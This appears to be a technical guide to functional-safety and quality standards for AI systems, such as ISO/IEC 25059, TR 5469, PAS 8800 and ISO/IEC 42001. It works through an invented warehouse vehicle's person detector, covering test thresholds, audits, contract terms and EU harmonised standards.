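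Faults in voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The position of the bit mattered because bits 3 to 12 help set the size of the number, while later bits add ever finer detail. Fixing bit 11 at 1, for example, turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6 but leaves 0.8 unchanged, because that bit is already 1. This is why the same voltage fault had no effect while the battery was fairly full but caused large errors below about 44% charge. Testing only a full battery would therefore have missed the worst voltage fault. For current, the largest errors came above about 73% charge, with bit 12 fixed at 1. For temperature, they came below about 33%, also with bit 12.

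An assessor also could not have predicted the errors from the inputs alone. Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature readings more than the other inputs, but the resulting estimates changed least. The researchers suggest that the model gives the inputs different weights internally. They conclude that detecting stuck bits is critical and that the safety cage is a good boundary between the two standards. They have not yet tested the monitor.

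These results show that the model is sensitive to faults, but not how often a fault would lead to overcharging. Skoglund and colleagues identify underestimates as the main danger, yet both of their error measures treat underestimates and overestimates alike. The most severe faults may also be the easiest to catch, since a reading of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 is obviously wrong. But fixing bit 13 at 1 turns 0.6 into 0.85, which looks normal. To detect this error, the monitor would need a second source to compare against. Even a monitor wired directly to the sensor would miss it if the bit is stuck only in the model's copy of the reading.

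### How far the standards cover known limitations

Stuck bits are faults, but neural networks also have weaknesses when nothing is broken. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared nine standards, reports and laws with five of them:

- Generalisation: the network fails in situations unlike its training data.
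- Efficiency: it needs so much computing power that its results may come too late for the car to brake.
- Explainability: engineers cannot see why it made a mistake.
- Plausibility: it confidently reports impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- Robustness: small changes to the input, including deliberate ones, cause errors.

They found that PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but that the nine documents do not fully cover the five limitations. They also report that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 does contain some relevant material, though, because ISO names one of its annexes as a source of the concepts in PAS 8800.

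Pavlitska and colleagues then assessed each limitation twice for a highly automated car, once as a cause of accidents under ISO 26262 and once as an opening for attackers under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Implausible outputs were a relatively minor safety problem, partly because the driver might regain control, but a more serious security problem. Poor robustness was serious in both assessments. For example, an attacker could put a sticker on a parked vehicle that makes the network treat the road as empty. Safety engineers looking only for faults could miss this attack, as could security engineers looking only for break-ins.

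The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts, and the ratings cover only cameras. The comparison of documents is also limited, because a standard can mention a problem without helping to solve it. The five limitations are more useful as a checklist for an assurance case than as a ranking of risks.

### What the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series should add

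The warehouse vehicle's manufacturer can borrow methods from PAS 8800 but cannot claim conformity with it, because its product is not a road vehicle. The TS 22440 series should help industries in this position. The original proposal, published by BSI, argues that general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. It lists autonomous mobile robots, a category that includes the warehouse vehicle, as an early use.

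TR 5469 describes properties, risks and methods. Part 1 of TS 22440 is to set requirements on the same subjects. For example, a manufacturer can learn from TR 5469 that poor light is a hazard and that testing at several light levels is one way to investigate it. An invented requirement might be "The developer shall specify the lowest light level for the safety function and test it at that level." An assessor could then ask for the figure and the test results. According to BSI, the examples in Part 3 will come with general considerations on how security threats can affect safety, which are relevant to attacks like the one using the sticker.

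Part 1 is meant to work alongside existing functional safety standards, so the manufacturer would still use IEC 61508 to set the integrity level of the stop and design its brakes and circuits, and would use Part 1 for the detector. PAS 8800 has a similar relationship with ISO 26262. It adapts ideas from TR 5469, such as patterns for redundant designs, but does not adopt its usage levels or technology classes. It does match AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient to class I, and the uses of AI that PAS 8800 covers to usage levels A1, A2 and C.

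None of the three parts had been published as of December 2026, and national bodies still have to approve the final texts. Their subjects come from TR 5469, so a manufacturer that records its evidence under that report's headings now should have less to rearrange later, although it cannot yet know which evidence will be sufficient.

### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers another way to handle AI that changes. According to *LAAF* (2026), US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software with AI introduces "predetermined change-control plans", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

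Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its plan allows retraining for two more camera models if the new version detects the disease in at least 90% of 1,000 new photographs of diseased eyes from each camera. If the retrained software detects 93% of cases with one camera and 88% with the other, the company can release it for the first camera only. Adding glaucoma detection is outside the plan and needs a new application.

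Under PAS 8800, the carmaker approves modified AI after making the change, whereas the regulator agrees to the rules of an FDA plan before the new version exists. Agreeing in advance saves time on routine changes, but the company has to predict them, so a plan cannot help with a problem that nobody foresaw. The company also has to use new test photographs each time. If it tried 20 versions on the same 1,000 photographs and released the best one, that version's score would partly reflect luck.

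The warehouse vehicle's manufacturer could write a similar plan before it retrains its detector on more pictures of wheelchair users. The plan would state how many new encounters to stage, how many misses to allow for each group of people, and what happens if the detector gets better at detecting wheelchair users but worse at detecting people standing up. Setting these limits in writing beforehand would prevent anyone from quietly relaxing them after seeing the results.

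## Setting quality requirements and measuring against them

Before it retrains its detector, the warehouse vehicle's manufacturer needs written limits that someone else can check. "The vehicle detects people reliably" is too vague, because the manufacturer and the logistics company could run the same tests and still disagree about whether the vehicle passed. ISO and IEC have a family of standards for turning such statements into measurable requirements, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts that family to AI.

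### The SQuaRE family

SQuaRE stands for "Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation". In the draft *Measurement of product quality*, ISO/IEC (2026) sort the family by number:

| Numbers | Job |
|---|---|
| 25000–25009 | Shared terms and management of the work |
| 25010–25019 | Quality models |
| 25020–25029 | Measures, with formulas |
| 25030–25039 | Writing quality requirements |
| 25040–25049 | Evaluating a product |
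| 25050–25099 | Extensions, including those for cloud services and AI |

A quality model is a structured list of characteristics, such as reliability and security, that people can use to write and check requirements. SQuaRE has separate models for products, data, IT services and quality in use. Quality in use is how well a system serves people and limits harm in its actual context. For example, product quality covers how quickly the vehicle's brakes respond, while quality in use covers whether the warehouse ships its orders on time and nobody gets hurt. The current quality-in-use model, from ISO/IEC (2023), has three main characteristics, which include beneficialness and freedom from risk, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019* page.

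The quality models contain no numbers, so testers calculate a score by putting counts into a formula. For "functional accuracy", the formula is *X* = 1 − *A*/*B*, where *B* is the number of test cases and *A* is the number that fall short of the required result. If software misclassifies 10 of 100 images, *X* is 0.9. Most SQuaRE measures also run from 0 to 1, with higher values being better.

The ISO/IEC measure "functional correctness" has the same form as functional accuracy but counts whole functions instead of test cases. A vehicle with 20 functions still scores 0.95 if person detection is the only one that fails. Functional accuracy is therefore more useful for a product whose safety depends on one trained model.

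### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 25059 keeps the general characteristics, such as maintainability and compatibility, and extends them. ISO/IEC explain that AI systems can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt during operation. The first edition adds these entries:

| Entry | Belongs to | Meaning | Example from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
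| Functional correctness (changed) | Functional suitability | How far the system gives correct results with the precision people need | Share of people it detects |
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | How accurately the system takes information from data or its past actions and uses it in later predictions | Better detection of winter coats after retraining |
| Robustness | Reliability | How far the system keeps its correctness "under any circumstances" | Detection in glare or dust |
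| User controllability | Usability | How far a user can intervene appropriately and in time | A picker sends a waiting vehicle down another aisle |
| Transparency | Usability; also satisfaction, in quality in use | How far appropriate information reaches the relevant people | The operator receives the lighting limits |
| Intervenability | Security | How far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm | A remote operator stops the vehicle |
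| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Freedom from risk, in quality in use | How far the system reduces potential risk to society | Limits on using the camera to watch staff |

The definition of functional correctness is the same as for ordinary software, with a note that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every situation. ISO/IEC therefore want developers to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. If 9,900 of 10,000 test images show an empty aisle, software that never reports a person is 99% accurate even though it misses every person.

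More adaptability is not always better, and ISO/IEC warn against treating it as a scale from bad to good. An adaptable system can reinforce its own earlier choices. For example, a route planner that avoids an aisle after two delays there collects no new data about it, so it may keep avoiding the aisle indefinitely after the obstruction has gone. A system can also count as adaptable without learning continuously, for instance by switching between a daytime model and a night-time model.

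Intervenability requires that the operator can see what state the system is in and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. A stop button alone may not be enough. If the vehicle has pinned someone against a shelf, stopping it leaves the person trapped, so the operator also needs to be able to reverse it.

Societal and ethical risk mitigation is the broadest entry. A note to its definition lists accountability, fairness, privacy, labour practices, respect for the rule of law and several other subjects. No single number could cover them all, so a team has to pick the subjects its system affects and write a requirement for each. Fairness has no entry of its own in the product model, so engineers who work only from that model can easily overlook it.

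The product quality clause of ISO/IEC 25059 contains only one requirement, marked by the word "shall", and it covers only how to interpret the characteristics carried over unchanged from the general model. A supplier could meet this requirement with a vehicle that fails to detect any people. A claim that a product's quality "conforms to ISO/IEC 25059" is therefore almost meaningless unless the supplier also shows its quality requirements and the results measured against them.

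### What the draft second edition changes

The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 cites the 2011 version of ISO/IEC 25010, the general product model, by date, so its users still have to use that version even though ISO/IEC replaced it in 2023. This matters for the vehicle because the 2011 model has no safety characteristic. Europe has the same gap because CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) adopted the first edition unchanged.

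The draft second edition that CEN circulated brings in the 2023 models. "Usability" becomes "interaction capability" and "portability" becomes "flexibility". Safety gets five sub-characteristics: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. A buyer who signs a contract before the new edition comes out can cite ISO/IEC 25010:2023 separately to cover safety.

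The draft also adds a model for AI services, with three characteristics. Traceability is how far someone can link the results of the service to users' needs. For example, if the manufacturer sells detector updates by subscription, someone could match an update to the logistics company's complaint about night shifts. Service adaptability covers changes in things like staff skills or how the supplier communicates. Customizability is how far the supplier can tailor the service when a customer asks.

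The draft makes environmental sustainability part of performance efficiency, next to time behaviour and the use of computing resources. It defines the other AI-specific entries in the product model as degrees, such as the degree to which a user can intervene, but defines environmental sustainability as a state in which an ecosystem survives for present and future generations. This definition is hard to apply to a product because nobody can measure an ecosystem's survival by testing one vehicle. A team would do better to set a limit on something it can count, such as kilowatt-hours per 1,000 pallets.

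The draft also adds vocabulary for control. A "controller" is an authorised person or other external agent, and a "control point" is a part of the system, such as a switch, where the controller can act. The definition of "control" has a note about social sustainability and citizen engagement, evidently copied from another entry by mistake. ISO/IEC may well have corrected this since. The draft keeps intervenability under security but now puts fail-safe behaviour under safety, so a team looking for requirements on stopping the vehicle has to check both.

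### From a risk to a decision

With the risk assessment finished, the vehicle's manufacturer could write and test its quality requirements as follows:

1. Choose characteristics from the risks. For each risk in the register, ask which characteristic would have to be poor for the event to happen. Then go through the rest of the model to look for gaps. The missed-person risk leads to functional correctness, and the dim-lighting risk leads to robustness.
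2. Choose a measure. In the draft measurement standard, ISO/IEC recommend a baseline set of general measures for each characteristic. Teams can change or drop a measure if they justify it.
3. Set the threshold and write down the reason. The reason might be a tolerable level of risk, the performance of the system being replaced, or a limit in the customer's contract.
4. State the conditions, such as light, speed, load and who is in the aisle.
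5. State the sample: how many tests, with which people, and how independent they have to be.
6. Test with data that the developers did not use for training or for choosing between models.
7. Decide by the rule in the requirement. If the result fails, change the system or restrict its use. Changing the threshold needs a new reason and the approval of whoever accepted the old one.

Four requirements for the vehicle might look like this, with invented figures:

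| | Missed people | Needless stops | Dim light | Manual stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Functional correctness | Functional correctness | Robustness | Intervenability |
| Measure | People missed per 1,000 encounters | Stops with nobody in the path, per eight-hour shift | Cases per 1,000 in which the software finds a person at 500 lux but misses the same person at 200 lux | Share of button presses after which braking takes more than 0.3 seconds to begin |
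| Threshold | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 2 | Below 1% |
| Conditions | At least 200 lux; up to 2 metres per second; the clothes staff normally wear | Normal traffic in three warehouses | Same posture and position at both light levels | Full load; a simulated fault during a third of the presses |
| Sample | 20,000 encounters | 100 shifts | 2,000 matched pairs | 400 presses |

In each case, the vehicle passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold. The interval is the range of true rates that fit the test result reasonably well. This is stricter than requiring only the average to be below the threshold. For needless stops, 80 stops in 100 shifts would pass, because the interval runs from 0.63 to just under 1 per shift, but 81 would fail. For dim light and the manual stop, a single bad result means failure.

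The intervals assume that results are independent. One flickering lamp could cause ten needless stops in an hour, and the true uncertainty would then be larger than calculated. The manufacturer could treat a burst of stops with the same cause as a single event, but it has to decide this before the test.

### Documents that help with each step

Several ISO/IEC documents support this procedure. TS 25058 helps a team choose what to test, the 5259 series covers the data, the 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and the 42119 series covers the testing process.

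ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) covers evaluation. For many characteristics, it only refers the reader, in one sentence, to the 2016 measurement standard. It gives fuller guidance where AI differs from other software. To evaluate functional correctness, for example, it suggests scenarios, simulation, field trials, expert panels, comparison with a similar system, and metamorphic testing. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. A mirror image of a person still shows a person, so if the software detects the person in only one of the two images, it has made a mistake. The tester can find such mistakes without labelling any pictures.

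For control functions, ISO/IEC list four things to check: whether the function does the right thing, how long it takes, whether it still works during a fault, and how many operations the person must perform. The manual-stop requirement covers the first three. The manufacturer should add to it that one press must stop the system, since a stop that needs a password would be of little use in an emergency.

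Two of the recommendations need care in a safety function. ISO/IEC recommend agreeing a model's final settings, such as the cut-off for reporting a person, with business users. For the vehicle, that could repeat the mistake of saving €100,000 in delays while tripling the chance of a collision, so a safety engineer has to approve the settings too. ISO/IEC also recommend that every AI system be able to adapt to new data, through continuous learning or automated retraining. TR 5469 rules out continuous learning for software that orders the stop, so the manufacturer would have to use retraining and test each new version before installing it.

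The ISO/IEC 5259 series extends SQuaRE's general model of data quality, ISO/IEC 25012, for AI. Part 1 defines data quality by whether the data meet an organisation's requirements for a specified context, so the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The manufacturer's 50,000 training pictures, of which 40 show wheelchairs, might be adequate for software that counts pallets but are inadequate for software that protects people. To match its quality requirements, the manufacturer needs data requirements, such as a minimum number of pictures for each posture, type of clothing and light level.

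The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. A formal method can prove a property of every input in a small region, for example that changing a particular image's brightness by up to 2% never changes the network's output. A statistical method samples a far wider range of inputs and can find failures, but it cannot prove that there are no others.

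The Part 3 draft, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (ISO/IEC, 2025), separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise tests the recogniser inside its domain, and Austrian German tests it outside. For the vehicle, a dusty lens in a bright aisle is inside the domain and an outdoor yard is outside. The manufacturer does not have to make the vehicle work in the yard, but it is useful to know whether the vehicle would stop there or drive on.

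The draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment, and to test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations. It recommends using statistical methods to check whether a network stays robust when the hardware changes. A network that passed its tests on a large computer may behave differently after engineers convert its numbers to a less precise format to run on the vehicle's small chip.

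One way the draft gives to assess robustness is to measure how much performance drops from normal to abnormal conditions and compare that drop with the threshold. Used alone, this method can pass a system that performs poorly in both conditions. A detector that misses 20% of people in both bright and dim light has a drop of zero, so it counts as robust. The manufacturer therefore needs the requirement on missed people as well as the one on dim light. The method also relies on the measured drop, which may be low by chance in a small test, so the manufacturer should use a confidence interval here too.

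ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Overview of testing AI systems*, in November 2025. It applies the general software testing standards to AI, and the team chooses its tests to match the risks. ISO/IEC suggest using the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 as a checklist for finding those risks, so the model can help at the start of the process as well as at the end.

Ordinary software goes through unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. For AI, ISO/IEC add data quality testing and model testing, normally between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing would check for the missing wheelchair pictures, and model testing would measure the detector's misses on stored images. System testing then shows whether the whole vehicle stops in time. Finding a problem in the data is much cheaper than finding it in a test with volunteers in an aisle.

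Part 2 is one of the few documents in this area that a company can meaningfully claim to follow, because it contains requirements. Testing must follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, and test records must follow 29119-3. These requirements apply to the testing process rather than its results, so the process can conform even if the vehicle fails every test.

In Part 2, "concept drift" means that the statistical properties of the inputs change and the model gets worse. In TR 5469, the term also involves a change in the right answer for a given input. A test plan that includes monitoring for "concept drift" should state which change it means, because a change in the inputs, such as new winter coats, calls for different checks than a change in the right answer, such as one caused by a faster vehicle.

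Part 3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing. A vote on the draft ended in September 2025, and the text then went back to the committee. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for approval on 6 February 2026. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and Part 8 covers systems that generate text from prompts.

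The 2025 draft of Part 3 includes calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the detector reports an average confidence of 95% that the aisle is empty, but the aisle is empty only 76% of the time. The ratio of confidence to accuracy is 1.25, so the detector is overconfident. ISO/IEC TS 25058 suggests that a system switch to a back-up when its confidence is low, but an overconfident detector would switch too rarely.

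### A detector that passes on average

In the retrained detector's first tests, all the volunteers wore reflective vests. Suppose the manufacturer now tests it against the requirement on missed people, with a realistic mix of clothes. The invented results are:

| Clothing | Encounters | People missed | Misses per 1,000 | 95% confidence interval | Below 1 per 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective vest | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
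| Light or bright clothes | 10,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.7 | Yes |
| Dark clothes | 2,000 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.7 to 7.9 | No |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Yes |

The detector meets the requirement as worded, because the overall interval ends at 0.9, below the limit of 1. But eight of the ten people it missed wore dark clothes, although people in dark clothes account for only a tenth of the encounters. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even the lower end of the interval for this group is above the limit.

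The pass also depends on how many people in the test wore dark clothes. If the rates stayed the same, the average would reach the limit once dark clothes made up about 23% of encounters. A customer with navy-blue uniforms could easily exceed that. The ISO/IEC robustness draft has a similar example, in which a speech recogniser tested on equal numbers of men and women performs differently when 80% of speakers are men.

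TS 25058 already recommends testing the model on datasets with known groups of people, which would have caught the problem. The manufacturer recorded the clothing, but the requirement did not oblige anyone to act on it. A better requirement would be "Fewer than 1 person missed per 1,000 encounters in each of the following groups", followed by the groups and a minimum sample size for each.

A group can pass only if its sample is large enough. With 2,000 encounters, the dark-clothing group would have failed even with no misses, because the upper end of its interval would have been 1.8 per 1,000. A group needs about 3,700 encounters with no misses, or about 5,600 with one. The 3,700 is higher than the 2,995 in the earlier calculation because the intervals in the table split the 5% chance of error between both sides, while the earlier calculation put it all on one.

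A team cannot test every possible group this thoroughly, and testing more groups raises the chance that one passes by luck. If the detector's true miss rate were exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%. The manufacturer should use the hazard analysis to name the groups in advance, and treat any other pattern it finds afterwards as a reason for a new test.

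To fix the detector, the manufacturer would first check how many training pictures show dark clothes and in what light. For a more systematic approach, it could use TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which describes ways to treat unwanted bias in models of this kind. After retraining, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests for every group with new encounters.

In the meantime, the logistics company could require everyone in the aisles to wear a vest. This would help with staff, but visiting lorry drivers who don't know the rule are also the least likely to expect the vehicle. Lowering the vehicle's speed, or fitting a laser scanner that stops it for any obstacle, would help regardless of what people wear.

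### No thresholds

The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 does not set a minimum acceptable level of quality, which is likely to be the most common complaint about it. One supplier could accept 100 misses per 1,000 encounters and another could accept 1, and both could truthfully say that they used the standard. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the standard whether a detector is acceptable.

ISO/IEC reply that thresholds depend on the use, which is why TS 25058 leaves them out. The draft measurement standard lists the type of software, its integrity level and users' needs as factors. According to a note in the same draft, functional accuracy above 0.9 generally indicates high accuracy, depending on context. That general figure may be reasonable for sorting holiday photos, but in the warehouse a detector that scored 0.91 would miss 9 people in every 100.

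The reply is a convincing argument against universal numbers, but not against having the model require each developer to set and justify a threshold before testing. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires this for robustness without fixing any numbers. Until ISO/IEC extend the approach to other characteristics, a buyer can put the same requirement in a contract. Industry-specific committees can also agree on figures more easily, because they deal with a narrower range of uses.

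### "Under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC define robustness as the degree to which a system keeps its correctness "under any circumstances". No system can do this completely. For example, a camera can't detect people in a blackout, however well its developers trained it. ISO/IEC presumably do not expect perfection, since they define robustness as a degree, but measuring that degree still requires a list of circumstances. In the first edition, ISO/IEC name unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference and environmental conditions, but set no limits on these categories. The draft second edition keeps the wording.

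TS 25058 offers a more practical approach. It recommends that developers measure robustness under normal operating conditions, within a domain described by clearly defined attributes. For the vehicle, these might be light from 200 to 1,000 lux, a dry floor, and speeds of up to 2 metres per second. Developers should then test rare and abnormal events separately, look for where the system breaks down, and decide whether it is robust enough. They should also have a back-up for conditions in which the output is too uncertain to use.

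This wording could lead to a contract dispute. If the manufacturer promised a vehicle that is "robust as defined in ISO/IEC 25059", the logistics company could claim a breach the first time dust covered the lens. The manufacturer could answer that robustness is only a matter of degree, and they would have no way to settle the disagreement. The requirement on dim light avoids this problem because it specifies two light levels and a number.

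### Overlapping characteristics

The entries in the model overlap. Transparency appears under usability, in quality in use, and in the note on societal and ethical risk mitigation. Robustness is part of reliability, but ISO/IEC also list reliability among the environmental conditions that robustness covers. A remote stop button could come under user controllability or intervenability, depending on whether a user or an operator presses it, and in a small warehouse the same person is often both.

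The dark-clothing failure fits at least three categories. It is a shortfall in functional correctness for one group, a lack of robustness to changes in clothing, and possibly a fairness problem if the cleaners wear navy and the office staff do not. Fixing the failure matters more than classifying it, but the overlap can make a fix less likely. The engineer responsible for correctness might assume that the robustness team has dealt with clothing, while that team is testing only changes in lighting.

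Overlap is a bigger problem when people use the model to calculate a total score. If a buyer rated each entry out of ten and averaged the ratings, good documentation could count three times, and good ratings for installability and modularity could offset a failure to detect people in dark clothes. The product quality clause doesn't call for such an average, and using one would be a serious mistake for a system that can injure people.

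A good deal of overlap between characteristics is acceptable when the quality model is used as a checklist, because asking about the same problem twice takes little effort. A team can give each requirement one main characteristic and one responsible person, and note the other characteristics it affects. It is hard to know how much the checklist adds to what a competent team would have thought of anyway. Published cases in which someone applied the whole of ISO/IEC 25059 to a working system are hard to find, so a team that tries it would do well to record which requirements came from the risk assessment and which it added only after going through the model.

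## Using the standards in management systems, contracts, audits and legal compliance

Quality requirements go out of date if nobody maintains them. If the engineer who limited the warehouse vehicle's detector to 1 missed person per 1,000 encounters changes jobs, there may be nobody at the manufacturer who can explain the number two years later. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 to address such problems. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control the AI it develops or operates.

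The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 contain "shall" requirements, so an organisation can conform to the standard and obtain a certificate. But the requirements apply to the organisation, and none of them limits how many people a person-detection system may miss.

### Running the technical work through ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as the ISO standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system. The vehicle's manufacturer would work through it roughly like this:

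1. Policy. Top management approves an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The policy might state that no vehicle ships with a detector that has failed a safety requirement, and name the person who can stop a release. Each technical record, such as the disclosure record, also gets an owner.
2. Risk assessment. The manufacturer assesses its risks at planned intervals and before significant changes. It also has to assess the system's impact on individuals, groups and society, and take the results into account.
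3. Controls. Annex A lists 38 controls, from data quality to the reporting of concerns. The manufacturer compares them with its own plans and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.
4. Operation. Staff carry out the controls and keep records that show they did.
5. Internal audit. Someone who did not do the work checks whether staff follow the rules and whether the rules meet the standard.
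6. Management review. Top management considers the audit results, incidents and changes, and decides what to do about them.
7. Corrective action. The manufacturer looks for the cause of each failure. After the dark-clothing failure, for example, it should retrain the detector and also check its other requirements for limits that apply only to an average.

The controls in Annex A are short. One calls for the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, for example, but includes no test method or pass mark. The technical documents can supply the missing detail. The pairings below follow from the subjects of the documents, and are a suggestion rather than an official mapping:

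| Control in ISO/IEC 42001 | Technical document | Evidence from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5) | ISO/IEC 42005 | List of everyone who uses the aisles and how a miss would affect them |
| Requirements and specification (A.6.2.2) | ISO/IEC 25059; TR 5469 for safety functions | Limits on missed people, with reasons; usage level and technology class |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | TS 25058; ISO/IEC 42119-2; ISO/IEC 24029 series | Test plan and results for each type of clothing |
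| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | TR 5469 | Monthly miss rate in each warehouse |
| Data quality and provenance (A.7.4, A.7.5) | ISO/IEC 5259 series; dataset level of ISO/IEC 12792 | Number and source of pictures showing wheelchairs |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | ISO/IEC 12792; TS 6254 | Lighting limits; reason displayed for each stop |
| Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | None of the core documents | Notice of a near miss to other warehouses |
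| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Model level of ISO/IEC 12792 | Documentation of the image model from another company |

A company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without reading any of these technical documents if it has suitable methods of its own. The documents mainly spare it from having to develop those methods, and they also help outsiders judge the result.

### What a certificate covers

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds rules for AI, such as what auditors have to know and how much time an audit needs. A buyer should check that a national accreditation body has assessed the certification body, because otherwise nobody may have examined its competence.

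Under the general rules, the first certification audit has two stages. Auditors first check whether the organisation is ready, then whether its management system works in practice. They return at least once a year, and the certificate lasts three years.

Auditors look at samples. If the company has 12 AI systems and the auditors pick three at random to examine closely, there is a 75% chance that the vehicle is not among them. Samples of records can also miss problems. If 5% of the company's change records lack a required approval, an auditor who checks 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one such record, and would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance.

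Even a thorough audit would not establish that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditors check whether it has them and applies them. They do not test the vehicle in 20,000 aisle encounters. ISO/IEC 17021-1 reflects this limit by barring a company from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

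A certificate for the system itself would need a different kind of scheme, with product requirements and tests to check them. SC 42 has considered guidance on designing such schemes. The agenda in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) includes a ballot on ISO/IEC 25336, a proposed framework for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems.

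An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to the logistics company as reasonable evidence that someone at the manufacturer is responsible for handling near-miss reports, and that the reports will still be handled when that person is away. The logistics company should check the certificate's scope, because a certificate for "design of fleet management software" may not cover the team that trains the detector.

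### Turning the documents into contract terms

The note to the definition of "attestation" in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the European edition of the transparency taxonomy, warns that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. A buyer who wants a guarantee has to write it into the contract. The terms below are invented, but they show how much the wording matters:

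| Weak term | Problem | Better term |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplier is certified to ISO/IEC 42001." | Covers only the organisation | "The certificate's scope shall include the detection software. The supplier shall report any suspension within five working days." |
| "The supplier shall follow ISO/IEC 12792." | Sets no minimum disclosure | "Before delivery and each update, the supplier shall send the safety officer the information in 8.4.4 (functional limitations), 8.4.6 (precluded uses) and 8.5.9 (configuration management) of ISO/IEC 12792:2025." |
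| "Quality shall conform to ISO/IEC 25059." | Contains no threshold | "The software shall miss fewer than 1 person per 1,000 encounters in each listed clothing group, at 200 lux, with 95% confidence." |
| "The vehicle complies with TR 5469." | Nobody can conform to a Technical Report | "The supplier shall state the usage level and technology class of each AI component, with reasons and an independent assessor's opinion." |
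| "The AI shall be explainable." | Does not identify the reader or purpose | "After each stop, the screen shall display which sensor triggered it and where the obstacle was." |

The contract should give the edition year of each standard, or a revision could change the supplier's duties during the contract. It should also state what happens after a failed test. If the supplier's only duty is to "investigate", the logistics company may have to keep paying for a vehicle it cannot use. A better term would let the company take the vehicle out of service without charge until a new version passes.

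The contract needs a separate term for updates. The logistics company could require the supplier to repeat the tests for every clothing group and to keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

A company that buys three vehicles may have too little bargaining power to get all this. It should then insist on the limits that affect people's safety and on access to the test results, and give up the certificate clause first. If the supplier refuses to provide the results even under a confidentiality agreement, the company should consider another supplier.

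### Telling real use from a citation

An auditor can learn more by following one change through the company than by reading the whole policy manual. Suppose the manufacturer installed version 4.2 of the detector on 3 March. The auditor would ask what risk prompted the change, then ask to see the requirement with its threshold, the test results, the approval and the new information for operators. Next, the auditor would go to a warehouse, read the version number off a vehicle and measure the light at floor level.

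The dates should be in a sensible order. For example, if the manufacturer wrote the threshold after it had the results, it may have chosen a number that the detector could meet. The records should also agree with one another, so different light limits in the test report and on the operator's card would be a serious finding.

Other typical signs of failure are:

- Every document is dated within the two weeks before the audit.
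- The risk register has 40 entries, but none of them has ever changed a design or delayed a delivery.
- No test has ever failed.
- Two different products have identical lists of limitations.
- The statement of applicability excludes the controls on suppliers, although the detector uses another company's model.
- Staff can recite the title of the standard but do not know who can stop a release.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A new company has only new documents, and two vehicles with the same camera may well share limitations. The auditor should treat each sign as a reason to trace another change and to interview the people who did the work, without their managers present. Even if the incident log is empty, order pickers may know that a supervisor switches the detection off.

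### How a standard gets legal effect in the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on subjects such as risk management, data, transparency and accuracy. It leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how such a standard comes about:

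1. The Commission requests standards from the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard. The draft goes out for public comment, and the members of CEN and CENELEC then vote.
3. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard properly covers the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.
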